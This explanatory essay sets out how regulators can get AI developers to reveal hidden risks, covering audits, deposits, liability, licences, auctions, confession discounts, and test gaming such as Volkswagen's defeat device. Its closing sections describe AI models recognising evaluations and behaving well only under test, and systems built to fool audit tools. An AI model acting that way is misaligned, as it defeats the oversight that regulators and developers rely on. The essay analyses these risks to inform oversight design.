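Their condition for honesty is the deterrence condition for audits plus the cost of writing the explanation. If a false account takes more effort than a true one, lying is less attractive. In the running example, an extra cost of 20 would lower the required chance of detection from 25% to 20%. (The inequality printed in the paper has the sign of this cost reversed and would give 30%, but the correct version follows from the payoffs stated just before it.)

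In a test of the format, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as a trader and another as a risk manager. About half of the proposed trades were within the risk limits but close to them. When the trader attached claims, the manager approved over 96% of these borderline trades, whatever the audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always did. With claims, fewer than 1% of the trades it approved broke the limits.

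The experiment shows that the format can get a cautious reviewer to approve good proposals they would otherwise reject, but it provides much weaker evidence on whether audits deter lies. Approval was just as high when the manager never audited. All the borderline trades complied with the limits by design, so a manager who believed everything would have judged them correctly. The experiment also didn't compare the format with ordinary written explanations, so the fixed format may have mattered less than the extra information.

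In one test, the manager audited 30% of proposals. The trader gained 2 from an approved trade and lost 1 if an audit exposed a violation. Even if every audit caught the lie, lying would have earned the trader 1.1 on average (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1). Yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the limits. The threat of audits can't explain this, because a trader that maximised its payoff would have lied.

Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a reviewer might audit an agent less often as its record improves, and perhaps eventually stop. This would be risky with AI developers if their later systems are worth more than their early ones, because audits would become rarer just as lying became more profitable.

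They also found that checking one claim per audit kept out bad trades about as well as checking all four. A regulator shouldn't count on this. Suppose a developer's safety case consists of ten claims, the developer can hide a danger with one false claim, and checking that claim always exposes it. Checking one claim at random would then catch the lie 10% of the time. That is below the 25% needed in the running example, so it wouldn't deter lying even if the regulator checked one claim in every report. The regulator would have to check three claims in most reports.

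If a developer has to make five false claims to hide the danger, a single check catches one of them half the time, and the regulator needs to run that check on only half of the reports. The regulator should therefore ask for claims that have to be consistent with each other, such as how many times the developer ran a test, how much computing time the runs used and which employees were working on those days. A developer that lies about the number of runs then has to lie about the rest as well.

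## Can licences, deposits and liability make developers reveal what they know?

An accident doesn't prove that a developer lied, but a regulator can still make the developer pay for it. The regulator can then offer developers an option that costs more if their system is dangerous, and learn about each system from whether its developer takes the option. Economists call this screening. Car insurers do it when they sell a cheaper policy that makes the driver pay the first part of any claim. Careful drivers tend to choose it because they expect few claims.

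### A deposit that only safe developers will post

Suppose a developer must leave a deposit with the regulator before releasing its system, and loses the deposit if the system causes provable harm. A safe system causes provable harm with a probability of 1%, and a dangerous one with a probability of 30%. Safe systems did no harm in the running example until now, and the public's benefit of 400 from a safe release now takes the 1% into account. A release is still worth 100 to either developer.

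With a deposit of D, a release is worth 100 − 0.01D to a developer with a safe system and 100 − 0.3D to one with a dangerous system. If the deposit is between about 333 and 10,000, only developers with safe systems expect to profit from a release, so their decisions reveal which systems are safe. At 1,000, a developer with a safe system expects to keep 90, while one with a dangerous system expects to lose 200 and doesn't release it. The public gets the full 320 per developer without any audits.

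The regulator doesn't need exact figures for this to work. If dangerous systems caused provable harm only 15% of the time, a deposit of 1,000 would still deter their developers. But the regulator must be able to establish that harm occurred and which system caused it.

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) models regulators and a company that builds a machine-learning model as players in a repeated game. If the penalty is too low, the company may accept it rather than comply, and if it is too high, the company may not take part. The penalties are for failures of privacy and fairness, so the regulators must be able to measure both.

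Deposits also tie up money. Suppose the regulator holds each deposit for three years, and the developer could have earned four percentage points a year more by investing the money elsewhere. Holding the deposit then costs either type of developer about 12% of its value. The deposits that separate the types now run from about 238 to 769. The smallest costs a safe developer 31, compared with 3 for the smallest deposit that worked without the holding cost.

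### What a regulator pays for the truth

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson asked how to regulate a company that alone knows its costs. Suppose a power company supplies 100 units, and each unit costs it either 10 or 15. If the regulator pays whatever cost the company claims, a company with low costs can claim 15 and make a profit of 500. To get the truth, the regulator has to let the company make that 500 anyway, which is called its information rent. The regulator can reduce the rent by ordering only 60 units from any company that claims high costs, because lying then earns only 300. But a company whose costs really are high will also supply only 60 units.

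In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole model a regulator who can see what a company spent but not how hard it tried to save. The regulator does best by offering a menu of contracts. At one end, the company gets a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves. At the other, the regulator reimburses most of its costs. Companies that know they can produce cheaply choose the fixed price, which reveals that their costs are low.

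In the deposit example nobody collects a rent, because the regulator can threaten a dangerous developer with a loss large enough to keep it out. The regulator can't do this to a developer that has little to lose.

If a developer owns only 300, no deposit will reveal whether its system is safe. It can't post a deposit of 334, so a regulator that demands one prevents it from releasing even a safe system. If the regulator accepts 300 instead, a dangerous developer will post the deposit just as a safe one would, because it expects to lose 90 and gain 100.

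Paying developers to withdraw their systems could make them reveal what they know. Suppose the regulator offers 11 to any developer that withdraws its system and requires a deposit of 300 from the rest. A dangerous developer takes the 11 because a release is worth only 10 to it. A safe one turns the money down because it expects 97 from its release. The 11 is an information rent. One developer in five collects it, so the average cost to the regulator is 2.2 per developer.

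However, this scheme pays people for building something dangerous. Anyone who can build a dangerous and useless system for 5 can make a profit of 6 by withdrawing it. The regulator also has to keep its promise to pay. Once a developer has admitted the danger, the regulator could block the release without paying, and a developer that expects this won't admit anything.

Occasional audits would be better. If a developer that owns 300 loses all of it either when an audit exposes the danger or when the released system causes provable harm, lying yields 10 − 248p on average, where p is the audit rate. A rate of just over 4% is enough to deter lying, and costs about 1.3 per developer. The rate can be this low because the deposit already removes most of the profit from lying.

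An insurer could post the deposit for developers that lack the cash, but this can undo the screening. Suppose the deposit is 1,000 and the insurer can't tell the types apart. On average 6.8% of its clients will lose the deposit, so it charges each client 68. Both types pay and keep 32, and every dangerous system goes on sale. Like the regulator, the insurer then has to find out which developers' systems are dangerous, although it has a financial reason to inspect them. It may prefer not to insure these developers at all. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles mention in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

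### Harms too large, too late or too diffuse

Under liability, a court orders the developer to pay if its system causes harm. Unlike a deposit, this ties up no money in advance and doesn't shut out small companies, but victims can collect only what the developer still has. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do therefore has too little reason to prevent it. Steven Shavell called this the judgment proof problem in a 1986 article of that name.

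The next table shows how much money must be at stake in different circumstances to separate the two types of developer. A release is worth 100 in every case.

| Circumstances | Dangerous developer pays with probability | Safe developer pays with probability | Amounts that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 30% | 1% | 333 to 10,000 |
| Victims can trace only one harm in ten to its source | 3% | 0.1% | 3,333 to 100,000 |
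| Courts often blame the wrong system | 30% | 20% | 333 to 500 |
| Danger lies in a rare catastrophe | 0.1% | 0% | above 100,000 |

In the last row, a dangerous system has one chance in a thousand of doing harm worth 1,000,000. The expected harm is 1,000, as in the running example, but liability hardly deters the developer, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth 50,000, or five hundred times its gain from a release, would expect to lose 50 and gain 100. A large enough disaster might also leave no working court to hear a claim.

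Diffuse harms are hard to address through liability even when they are common. If a model slightly worsens the medical decisions of millions of people, few of them will know, and those who suspect it will struggle to show which model was responsible. A court could divide damages among all developers by market share, but safe and dangerous developers of the same size would then pay the same amount, so liability would not distinguish them however large the damages.

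Some harms take years to appear, and delay makes damages a weaker deterrent, just as it does fines. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a 30% chance of paying damages of 1,000 in twelve years no longer outweighs a release worth 100 today. A deposit that earns interest avoids this problem, because the developer would lose the accumulated interest too. The money would also still be there if the company had closed, but the regulator would have to hold it for twelve years.

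### Developers who sincerely believe they are safe

Deposits and liability separate developers by their beliefs about their systems, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing provable harm, but its developer sincerely puts the chance at 5%. The developer expects to lose 50 from a deposit of 1,000, so it posts the deposit. If it puts the chance at 1%, it behaves exactly like a developer with a safe system, whatever the deposit.

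Guerreiro and colleagues build their model around this kind of disagreement. One developer can release an algorithm in two periods. Neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm it will do to the public, but the developer is more optimistic, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. A limited release in the first period may reveal more about the harm, and both sides see the result before the second period.

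Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the company for the damage. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual damage makes the developer release, test and withdraw as the regulator would want. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay less tax than the regulator expects to collect, so it releases too much.

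The regulator could instead tax developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. In the model, though, the right tax is higher for optimistic developers. They underestimate the small part of the harm that they bear themselves, and they expect good news from a limited release, which makes them want to test on too many people. If the regulator asks developers what they expect, they will therefore all pretend to be pessimists.

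A crude tax is good enough in the second period, when the regulator can charge nothing for an algorithm it wants on the market and take all the revenue from one it doesn't. In the first period, the regulator wants a test of a particular size, but a given tax per user leads different developers to run tests of different sizes, so the regulator can only get the average about right. A cap on the number of users makes them all run tests of the same size. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a limited release followed by a decision to approve or withdraw, and show that this achieves the best possible outcome in their model even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

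They also work out how large the test should be. Let N be the population, and κ the number of users at which a test is certain to reveal something. A test on fewer users, μ, does so with probability (μ/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Let Λ be the expected later gain per person from learning about the harm, divided by the expected net loss from exposing one more person now. The best test size is

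μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

If α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.2, and only a release to everybody is sure to reveal the harm, the test should cover 1% of the population and has a 10% chance of revealing the harm. If a test on 1% of the population is certain to reveal the harm, the best size is still 1%. The regulator can therefore learn a great deal or almost nothing from the same exposure. A small test will reveal that a model gives bad advice to one user in fifty, but a test on a few thousand volunteers will probably not reveal that one malicious user in ten million would build a weapon with it.

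This policy works only if the regulator can count users, see the test results and enforce a withdrawal. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator can only allow or forbid it at the start. That would be the case for a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because it can't recall the copies.

The claim that the policy is optimal also depends on Guerreiro and colleagues' choice to measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. By that measure, a regulator that is too pessimistic would block useful systems, and its policy would still count as optimal. They acknowledge that liability does well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two sides mostly agree about the risks. They associate that view with the United States, and testing before approval with the European Union.

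One recent example the paper cites is Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026. Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release, which was meant to provide information about risks before a wider one. In the paper's theoretical model, a developer left to itself runs tests when the risk it faces is large enough, but on more people than the regulator would choose.

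### Licences as bets on a test

A regulator can tie a developer's money to test results rather than wait for harm. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each provider of an AI service pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence from a menu. The licence caps the provider's earnings at a level that depends on how its model does when the regulator samples the model's outputs. The menu is meant to offer every compliant provider a profitable licence, but no licence that lets a non-compliant provider recover its fee on average.

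One version works like repeated betting. Suppose a model must pass more than 90% of the regulator's tests, and the provider pays an entry fee of 15 for a licence that starts out worth the same amount. Each test multiplies the licence's value by 1 + λ(h − 0.9), where h is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the provider chooses the size of its bet, λ. With λ = 1, a pass multiplies the value by 1.1 and a failure by 0.1. The licence for a model with a true pass rate of 95% gains 5% per test on average, and the licence for one with a pass rate of 85% loses 5%. After 20 tests, the first licence is worth about 40 on average and the second about 5. The second provider doesn't enter because it can foresee this loss.

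These figures are averages, and the bet is risky even for a provider with a good model. A provider with a 95% pass rate has only a 36% chance of passing all 20 tests, and at λ = 1 a single failure reduces the value of its licence to about 9. With λ = 0.2 it would make money 74% of the time, but the licence would be worth only about 18 on average. The proposal assumes that providers judge the bet by its average return, which a small company might not be able to afford to do.

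Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can sort all providers correctly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. (They also need a technical condition about borderline cases.) A checklist usually fails the mixture requirement. Suppose a model must answer at least 80% of questions correctly in both medicine and law. One model gets 100% in medicine and 70% in law, and another gets the reverse. Neither complies, but a provider that sends each question to one of the two at random, with equal probability, gets 85% in both subjects and complies.

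The expected value of any licence to this provider is the average of its values to providers using either model alone. If no licence lets those two recover their fee, none lets this provider recover it either. So the regulator must either turn away a provider that satisfies the checklist or admit one that doesn't. It could turn away the provider that uses both models, or it could replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores, which satisfies the condition. But a weighted average lets a high score in one subject make up for a low one in another. That may be tolerable for medicine and law, but a safety regulator wouldn't want a high score for politeness to offset a model's knowledge of nerve agents.

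In one experiment, Singh and colleagues licensed two image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds. The first often relied on the background, so it tended to classify any bird over water as a water bird. The second had been trained to avoid this. The second model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the first model's never recovered its fee of 15. The result shows that the betting works when the regulator can describe in advance what a bad model does.

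The regulator must draw a fair sample of the model's outputs and score them without bias, but it doesn't need to see inside the model. Detecting rare failures takes very large samples. A model that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without such a failure. A developer might also train its model to do well on the test.

The licence must also account for everything the provider stands to gain from entering the market. In the example with λ = 1, a provider with a pass rate of 85% loses about 10 on average by entering. If being on the market is worth another 50 because it impresses investors, the provider will enter anyway.

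### Auctions for the safest model

Under a fixed standard, a developer has no reason to do better than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) suggests adding a prize. Developers submit their models by a deadline, and the regulator rejects those below the standard. It pairs the rest at random and rewards the developer of the more compliant model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster approval. This resembles an auction in which even the losers pay their bids, because no developer gets back what it spent on safety.

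Suppose developers value the prize at anything from 0 to 50, with all values equally likely. A developer that values it at 30 has a 60% chance of meeting a rival that values it less, so its chance of the prize is worth 18. In equilibrium it spends 9 more on safety than the standard requires, which leaves an expected gain of 9. The prize also attracts developers that would otherwise have stayed away. If meeting the standard costs this developer 100 and a release is worth only 95 to it, the expected gain of 9 outweighs the loss of 5, so it takes part.

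Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these figures from a model, using assumed distributions for the value of a release and of the prize, and no regulator or AI company has tried the scheme. The equilibrium also assumes that many developers bid independently. If only four companies could enter, they might agree to do the minimum and let chance decide who wins the prizes.

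The regulator needs to know more to run the auction than to run a deposit scheme. It has to give every model a compliance score, using the same kind of data as the developer. If it can do that reliably, hidden information is no longer a problem. The auction's benefit is that it gives developers a reason to take more care, which helps against hidden action. The auction also assumes that spending more on safety always raises the score, and that a single number can sum up how safe a model is.

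### A discount for confessing

Developers sometimes discover a danger after release. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that people who report their own violations should pay a lower fine than those who are caught. If the lower fine is slightly less than what violators would expect to pay by keeping quiet, they report themselves. The discount barely weakens deterrence because breaking the law still costs them almost as much. The authorities also no longer have to investigate those who confess.

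Suppose a developer has earned 40 from a release and expects to earn another 60 when it discovers that the system is dangerous. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the regulator finds out and fines it 1,000, so its expected fine is 300. If it confesses, it loses the remaining 60 and pays a reduced fine, so it will confess if that fine is below 240. The public then saves the cost of an investigation, and a dangerous system comes off the market early.

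If the discount is too large, a developer that knew about the danger from the start could release the system, earn 40, then confess and still profit, because the reduced fine would be below 40. So the fine for those who confess should be between 40 and 240. It could also rise with every week of delay, which might have led OpenAI to tell Services Australia about its model's break-in sooner than the four weeks it took.

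Self-reporting can't replace the regulator's own searches. If the chance of being found out falls from 30% to 10%, silence costs the developer only 100 on average, and it confesses only if the reduced fine is below 40. With a fine that low, it can profit by releasing a system it knows to be dangerous and confessing later. No reduced fine would then both encourage confessions and discourage the violation.

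### Simple designs or later audits

A regulator could also forbid systems that are too complicated for it to understand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares such a ban with allowing complex algorithms and auditing them afterwards. Its main example is a lender that predicts which borrowers will default. The regulator could require a formula with ten variables, which it can read in full, or allow a model with hundreds of variables and ask for a simplified summary of it.

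Whether the regulator should allow a complex model or insist on a rigid formula depends on how far the lender would distort its predictions and how much there is to learn from the data. Suppose the default rate averages 10% but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A rigid formula that always predicts 10% has an average squared error of 16. A complex model can follow the data, but a lender that wants to take more risks lowers its predictions by 3 points, for a squared error of 9. The complex model is better even without an audit. If the lender lowered its predictions by 5 points, the squared error would be 25, and the regulator should insist on the rigid formula.

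An audit can reduce the distortion while keeping the complex model. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator should audit the predictions that the lender has a motive to distort. Many tools for explaining algorithms instead describe how a model behaves on average, so a lender that underestimates risk only for the riskiest applicants could pass an audit based on such a tool. If the lender can gain from only one kind of distortion and the audit measures exactly that, the regulator gets the full benefit of the complex model with no distortion. If there are more kinds of distortion than the audit can measure, some remain.

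They advise against judging the lender only by how many borrowers default, because an honest lender might then turn down every risky applicant to protect itself against a recession.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The regulator sees only a simplified summary, which is realistic, but it must know in which direction the lender's interests differ from its own. The lender's loss from failing the audit is infinite, which rules out the case of a company with only 300 to lose. The regulator must also stick to the audit it announced. The 2021 draft includes a test on American credit-card data but omits the detailed results because the data provider was still reviewing them.

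The case for allowing complexity is weaker for the most capable AI models than for credit scores. A regulator may know that developers are tempted to understate a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and target its audit at that, but it can't target a danger nobody has thought of. Squared error is also a better measure of a lender's many small mistakes than of one irreversible disaster, where a small distortion in the wrong place could outweigh everything the complex model gets right. But nobody knows how to build a chatbot with only ten variables, so a strict ban on opaque models would ban nearly all chatbots. A regulator could instead restrict what a model may do, for example by keeping it away from power stations until somebody understands it better.

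Gillis and colleagues separate the time a rule applies to from the time someone checks compliance. A regulator can set a standard for the trained model as it stands before release, and inspect that model only if something later goes wrong. This saves most of the cost of auditing and still judges the developer on its own decisions. But an inspection after deployment may come too late to prevent harm, so the approach suits harms that a developer can repair or pay for. The developer would also have to keep an exact copy of the model it released, because it may have updated the original many times before the inspection.

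## How can developers, or the systems themselves, distort a test?

A developer may be able to lower the detection probability d, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed. In the running example, the regulator audits 31% of "safe" reports and each audit finds a danger 80% of the time (d = 0.8), so lying about a dangerous system gains nothing on average. If the developer can lower d to 0.2, the same lie gains 75 on average, so the developer would pay up to 75 for a way to fool the auditor.

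A regulator that notices the gaming can audit more often, up to a point. If gaming halves d to 0.4, the regulator has to audit 63% of reports, and its bill doubles from 10 to 20 per developer. If d falls to 0.2, it is below the threshold of 0.25, and no audit rate deters lying. A regulator that doesn't notice will keep auditing 31% of reports while every dangerous type lies, and the public will get 120 per developer, the same as with no audits. It will also trust a pass too much. If every developer reports "safe" and d is 0.2, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 17%, not to under 5% as the regulator believes.

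### Passing without being safe

A developer can improve a model's score on a safety test without making the model less dangerous. Suppose a regulator asks a model 500 published questions about weapons and counts how many it refuses to answer. The developer can train the model to refuse those 500 and others worded like them, while a user who words the request differently still gets an answer. A developer may also do this unintentionally if it uses the same questions to measure its own progress.

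A developer can also repeat a test. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so a model with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The same applies to official audits if developers can resubmit failed systems. In the running example, a dangerous system passes one audit in five, so d, the chance of catching it, falls to 0.21 if it gets seven attempts. Regulators have a good reason to allow second attempts, because audits sometimes fail safe systems. But if an audit fails 2% of safe systems, a system that failed once and then passed without any repair still has a 67% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should count the failures as well as the pass.

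Substitution means giving the auditor a different system from the one that customers use. The developer might submit a version with stricter filters, or send the auditor's requests to a safer model. It might also submit the right version and then update it a week later, which is normal practice for software and needs no bad intent. Some differences even help the auditor. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final version and also a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards, which makes it easier to see what the underlying model can do. (Cryptography may eventually let a developer prove which model produced an answer.)

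Finally, the same system can behave differently when someone is testing it. Comparing the copy submitted for testing with the copy sold does not reveal this, because the two are identical.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

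American laboratories test cars on rollers, following a standard procedure, so a test is easy to recognise. CIO's *EPA details how VW software thwarted emission tests* quotes the regulator's list of the signs Volkswagen's software used to detect one: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Volkswagen cheated because diesel engines force a compromise. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that adjusting an engine for better fuel economy raises its emissions of nitrogen oxides, so weaker controls on the road could give drivers more performance or lower fuel bills.

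The manufacturer had to test cars after production, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year itself. Neither programme found anything. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they had almost no chance of detecting this particular danger.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them to study three diesel cars after reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily in use. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes a scaled-down laboratory instrument, about the size of two shoe boxes, that analysed the exhaust while somebody drove the car around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American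 standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times as much. The third car, a BMW, met its targets, so the standard was achievable.

The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, roughly 62,000 times as much. The measurements didn't settle the matter, because Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted using the device only in September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation.

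Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove that a manufacturer installed a defeat device. An engine tuned carefully for the test conditions could also perform worse elsewhere. *Emissions from most diesel cars in Europe greatly exceed laboratory testing levels* (Chu, 2018) reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found such gaps at other manufacturers too. The extra pollution affects the public either way, but a regulator that wants to punish deception has to find out what caused the gap.

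### Scoring the worst version

A regulator that publishes its test in advance can still make it harder to game. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a platform that recommends content to children. A program scores each item from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the platform passes if the average score of its recommendations is no higher than a set limit. The platform's operator wants to recommend whatever keeps users watching.

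A scoring program may give the same harmful video different scores when its caption or thumbnail changes. In the paper's main example, a harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form, while an equally harmful altered version scores 0.15. If the limit is 0.20, the platform can pass by recommending only the altered version.

Burnat and Davidson propose that the regulator publish groups of versions that it considers equivalent, and give every version the highest score in its group. Altering a caption then gains the platform nothing. They compare this rule with two alternatives at a limit of 0.20:

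| Score given to each version | Harmful share of recommendations | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 100% | 0.82 |
| The average of its group | 14.6% | 0.68 |
| The highest in its group | 7.4% | 0.67 |

The last figure comes from mixing the platform's most popular harmless item, which scores 0.14, with the harmful item, which now scores 0.95 in every version. A mixture with 7.4% of the harmful item averages 0.20.

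The rule also gives a guarantee that holds whatever the platform wants. In the example, every harmful group has a top score of at least 0.85, so an average score of 0.20 means that at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5% of recommendations are harmful. But if the program hardly recognises one kind of harm and never scores it above 0.05, the formula gives a maximum of 400%, which guarantees nothing. Burnat and Davidson advise regulators to report such groups separately until they have a better detector.

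Mistakes in grouping the versions cause a similar problem. If the regulator labels one harmful version as harmless, the platform can choose to recommend only that version, so high average labelling accuracy gives little protection. The regulator needs to check every version or know the error rate for each.

The analysis covers only platforms that choose among known versions, not those that invent new ones or lobby the regulator over the groups. It also involved no real platforms. The scores in the example are made up, as are those in 500 randomly generated cases, where the rule cut the harmful share from 100% to 11.6% on average.

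A similar rule could apply to AI models. The regulator would ask each dangerous question in twenty wordings and fail the model on that question if it answered any of them. A model that answers 5% of wordings at random would then fail 64% of the questions. This strictness is reasonable because a malicious user can also try twenty wordings.

### Smaller samples and known dates

Many firms report to a regulator regularly for years, which gives them more chances to game the checks. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate twelve half-yearly reports. In each, a firm reports some rate, such as the share of complaints it handled correctly. The auditor checks some of the reports against the true rate and flags any gap too large to be chance. With a reported rate r based on n cases, it tolerates a gap of

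1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

At a rate of 50%, the check allows a discrepancy of 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. A firm that overstates its rate by five points will fail the check if it reports on 1,000 cases, but will pass if it finds a reason to report on only 100. In the simulations, the auditor did not catch this tactic under any of its timetables. With a rule requiring at least 500 cases, the auditor caught it at the first audit, though the rule would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to report.

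Another tactic was to estimate the rate in five defensible ways and report the highest estimate, which overstated the rate by 4.5 points on average. This resembles repeating a test until it passes, but is easier to justify because each estimate is reasonable on its own.

The firm could also exploit the audit timetable. If it knew which four of the twelve reports the auditor would check, it told the truth in those and overstated the rest, and no audit caught it. One auditor had promised to check every later report once it saw a suspicious gap, but it never saw one because the firm told the truth in every report the auditor checked.

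When the auditor drew the four dates at random and kept them secret, it caught the firm in all 30 simulations. But the firm cheated often. If it had overstated only one of twelve reports, four secret audits would have missed it two times in three. With three false reports, the firm would have escaped a quarter of the time.

The benchmark's figures don't come from real firms, and its auditor learns the exact true rate when it looks, which few real auditors do. Burnat and Davidson also don't assign costs or profits to anyone, so their results show which tactics defeat which checks but don't predict which tactics a firm would choose.

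### Blind spots created by privacy

Audit data may contain personal information. Differential privacy protects the people in the data by adding random noise to each published statistic, so that nobody can learn much about any one person from it. A privacy budget limits the total amount of information the auditor may extract, and a statistic that gets a larger share of the budget has less noise.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, ask what happens if a developer knows how the auditor has divided the budget among the statistics. The auditor also divides its follow-up work, such as investigations, among them. The developer then decides which problems to pay to fix, and cares about harm only to the extent that the auditor is likely to see it.

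Suppose a program that screens people makes too many mistakes about members of three groups. The harm to each group is 1 before any repairs, and the regulator considers harm to the first group three times as important as harm to either of the others. If the auditor treats the groups equally, the developer reduces the harm to each to 0.84. If the auditor gives the first group 60% of its follow-up work and 80% of the privacy budget, harm to that group falls to 0.69, but harm to each of the others falls only to 0.95. The total harm, weighted by importance, is then 3.97, compared with 4.19 under equal treatment.

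In this example, the developer has repaired only what the auditor could see, without lying or interfering with the audit. The result is good because the auditor looked hardest where harm mattered most. A privacy rule could easily have the opposite effect, since the same protection adds more noise to a small group's error rate than to a large group's.

Burnat and Davidson prove that this response does more damage than dividing repairs equally in one special case, where two problems are equally harmful, the developer spends its whole repair budget, and the problem that is harder to see matters enough to the regulator. In other cases the response can help or hurt. They also show that giving the most attention to the greatest harms isn't always best, because extra accuracy is worth more for some statistics than for others.

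Their proposed method chooses an audit plan by predicting the developer's response. In simulations, it reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 5–14% compared with an equal division when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. But the plans they tested did about equally well at the tightest privacy budget. The model covers a single audit and assumes the developer can't tamper with the noise. No one yet knows whether real developers respond to audits this way.

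### What a black-box audit cannot rule out

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as the EPA ran cars and measured their exhaust. If the auditor draws 3,000 requests at random from real use and the system handles all of them safely, the auditor can be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than one such request in a thousand. This conclusion covers only requests like those in the sample, sent in the same circumstances. If someone had trained the system to misbehave whenever a message contained a particular six-digit code, 10,000 tests with random codes would have a 1% chance of finding that code.

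The auditor also can't tell from the outputs why the system produced them. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company can explain an unfair model with a simple set of rules that looks fair and still agrees with most of the model's decisions. A rejected applicant who asked for an explanation would get a plausible one that has little to do with the real reasons.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a system that, like a car with a defeat device, behaved differently when it was being tested. Auditors often use programs that explain a model by changing its inputs slightly and observing how its decisions change. The altered inputs tend to look unlike real people, so Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them. Their system, described in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, discriminated by race in real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected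 an altered input. The explanations therefore didn't reveal the discrimination. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues more generally that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a system and observing its outputs.

Contag, Li and colleagues eventually analysed the software in Volkswagen's engine computers, and their paper, *How They Did It*, argues that standardised black-box testing had created the opportunity to cheat. An expert can read the instructions in engine software, but an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so finding a defeat device among them would be much harder.

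### When the system is the obstacle

Volkswagen designed its software to detect tests. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anybody intending it, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". Its developer may be trying as hard as the regulator to find out how the model behaves.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test 50% of the time by guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tried, did the equivalent of 83%, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that "we are losing the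 ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe that nobody is watching, though this is his own judgement and he is not citing a published rate.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a dangerous model recognises an audit with probability a and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If the audit detects it with probability 0.8 when it doesn't recognise the test, the overall detection probability is 0.8 × (1 − a), which falls below the threshold of 0.25 once a reaches about 0.69. If an audit has many parts and the model always misbehaves in any part it mistakes for real use, the auditor needs only one part that the model mistakes for real use.

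Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for any goal far beyond the task itself. He also warned that test results are weak evidence of what happens in other settings.

A model that behaves well only under test weakens several defences at once. Suppose an honest developer tests its system before reporting, and its test and the regulator's audit each catch 80% of dangerous systems. If the two tests miss dangers independently, only 4% of dangerous systems pass both. If the misses occur because the model detects that it is being tested, it may detect both tests, and up to 20% could pass both, as many as would pass one test alone.

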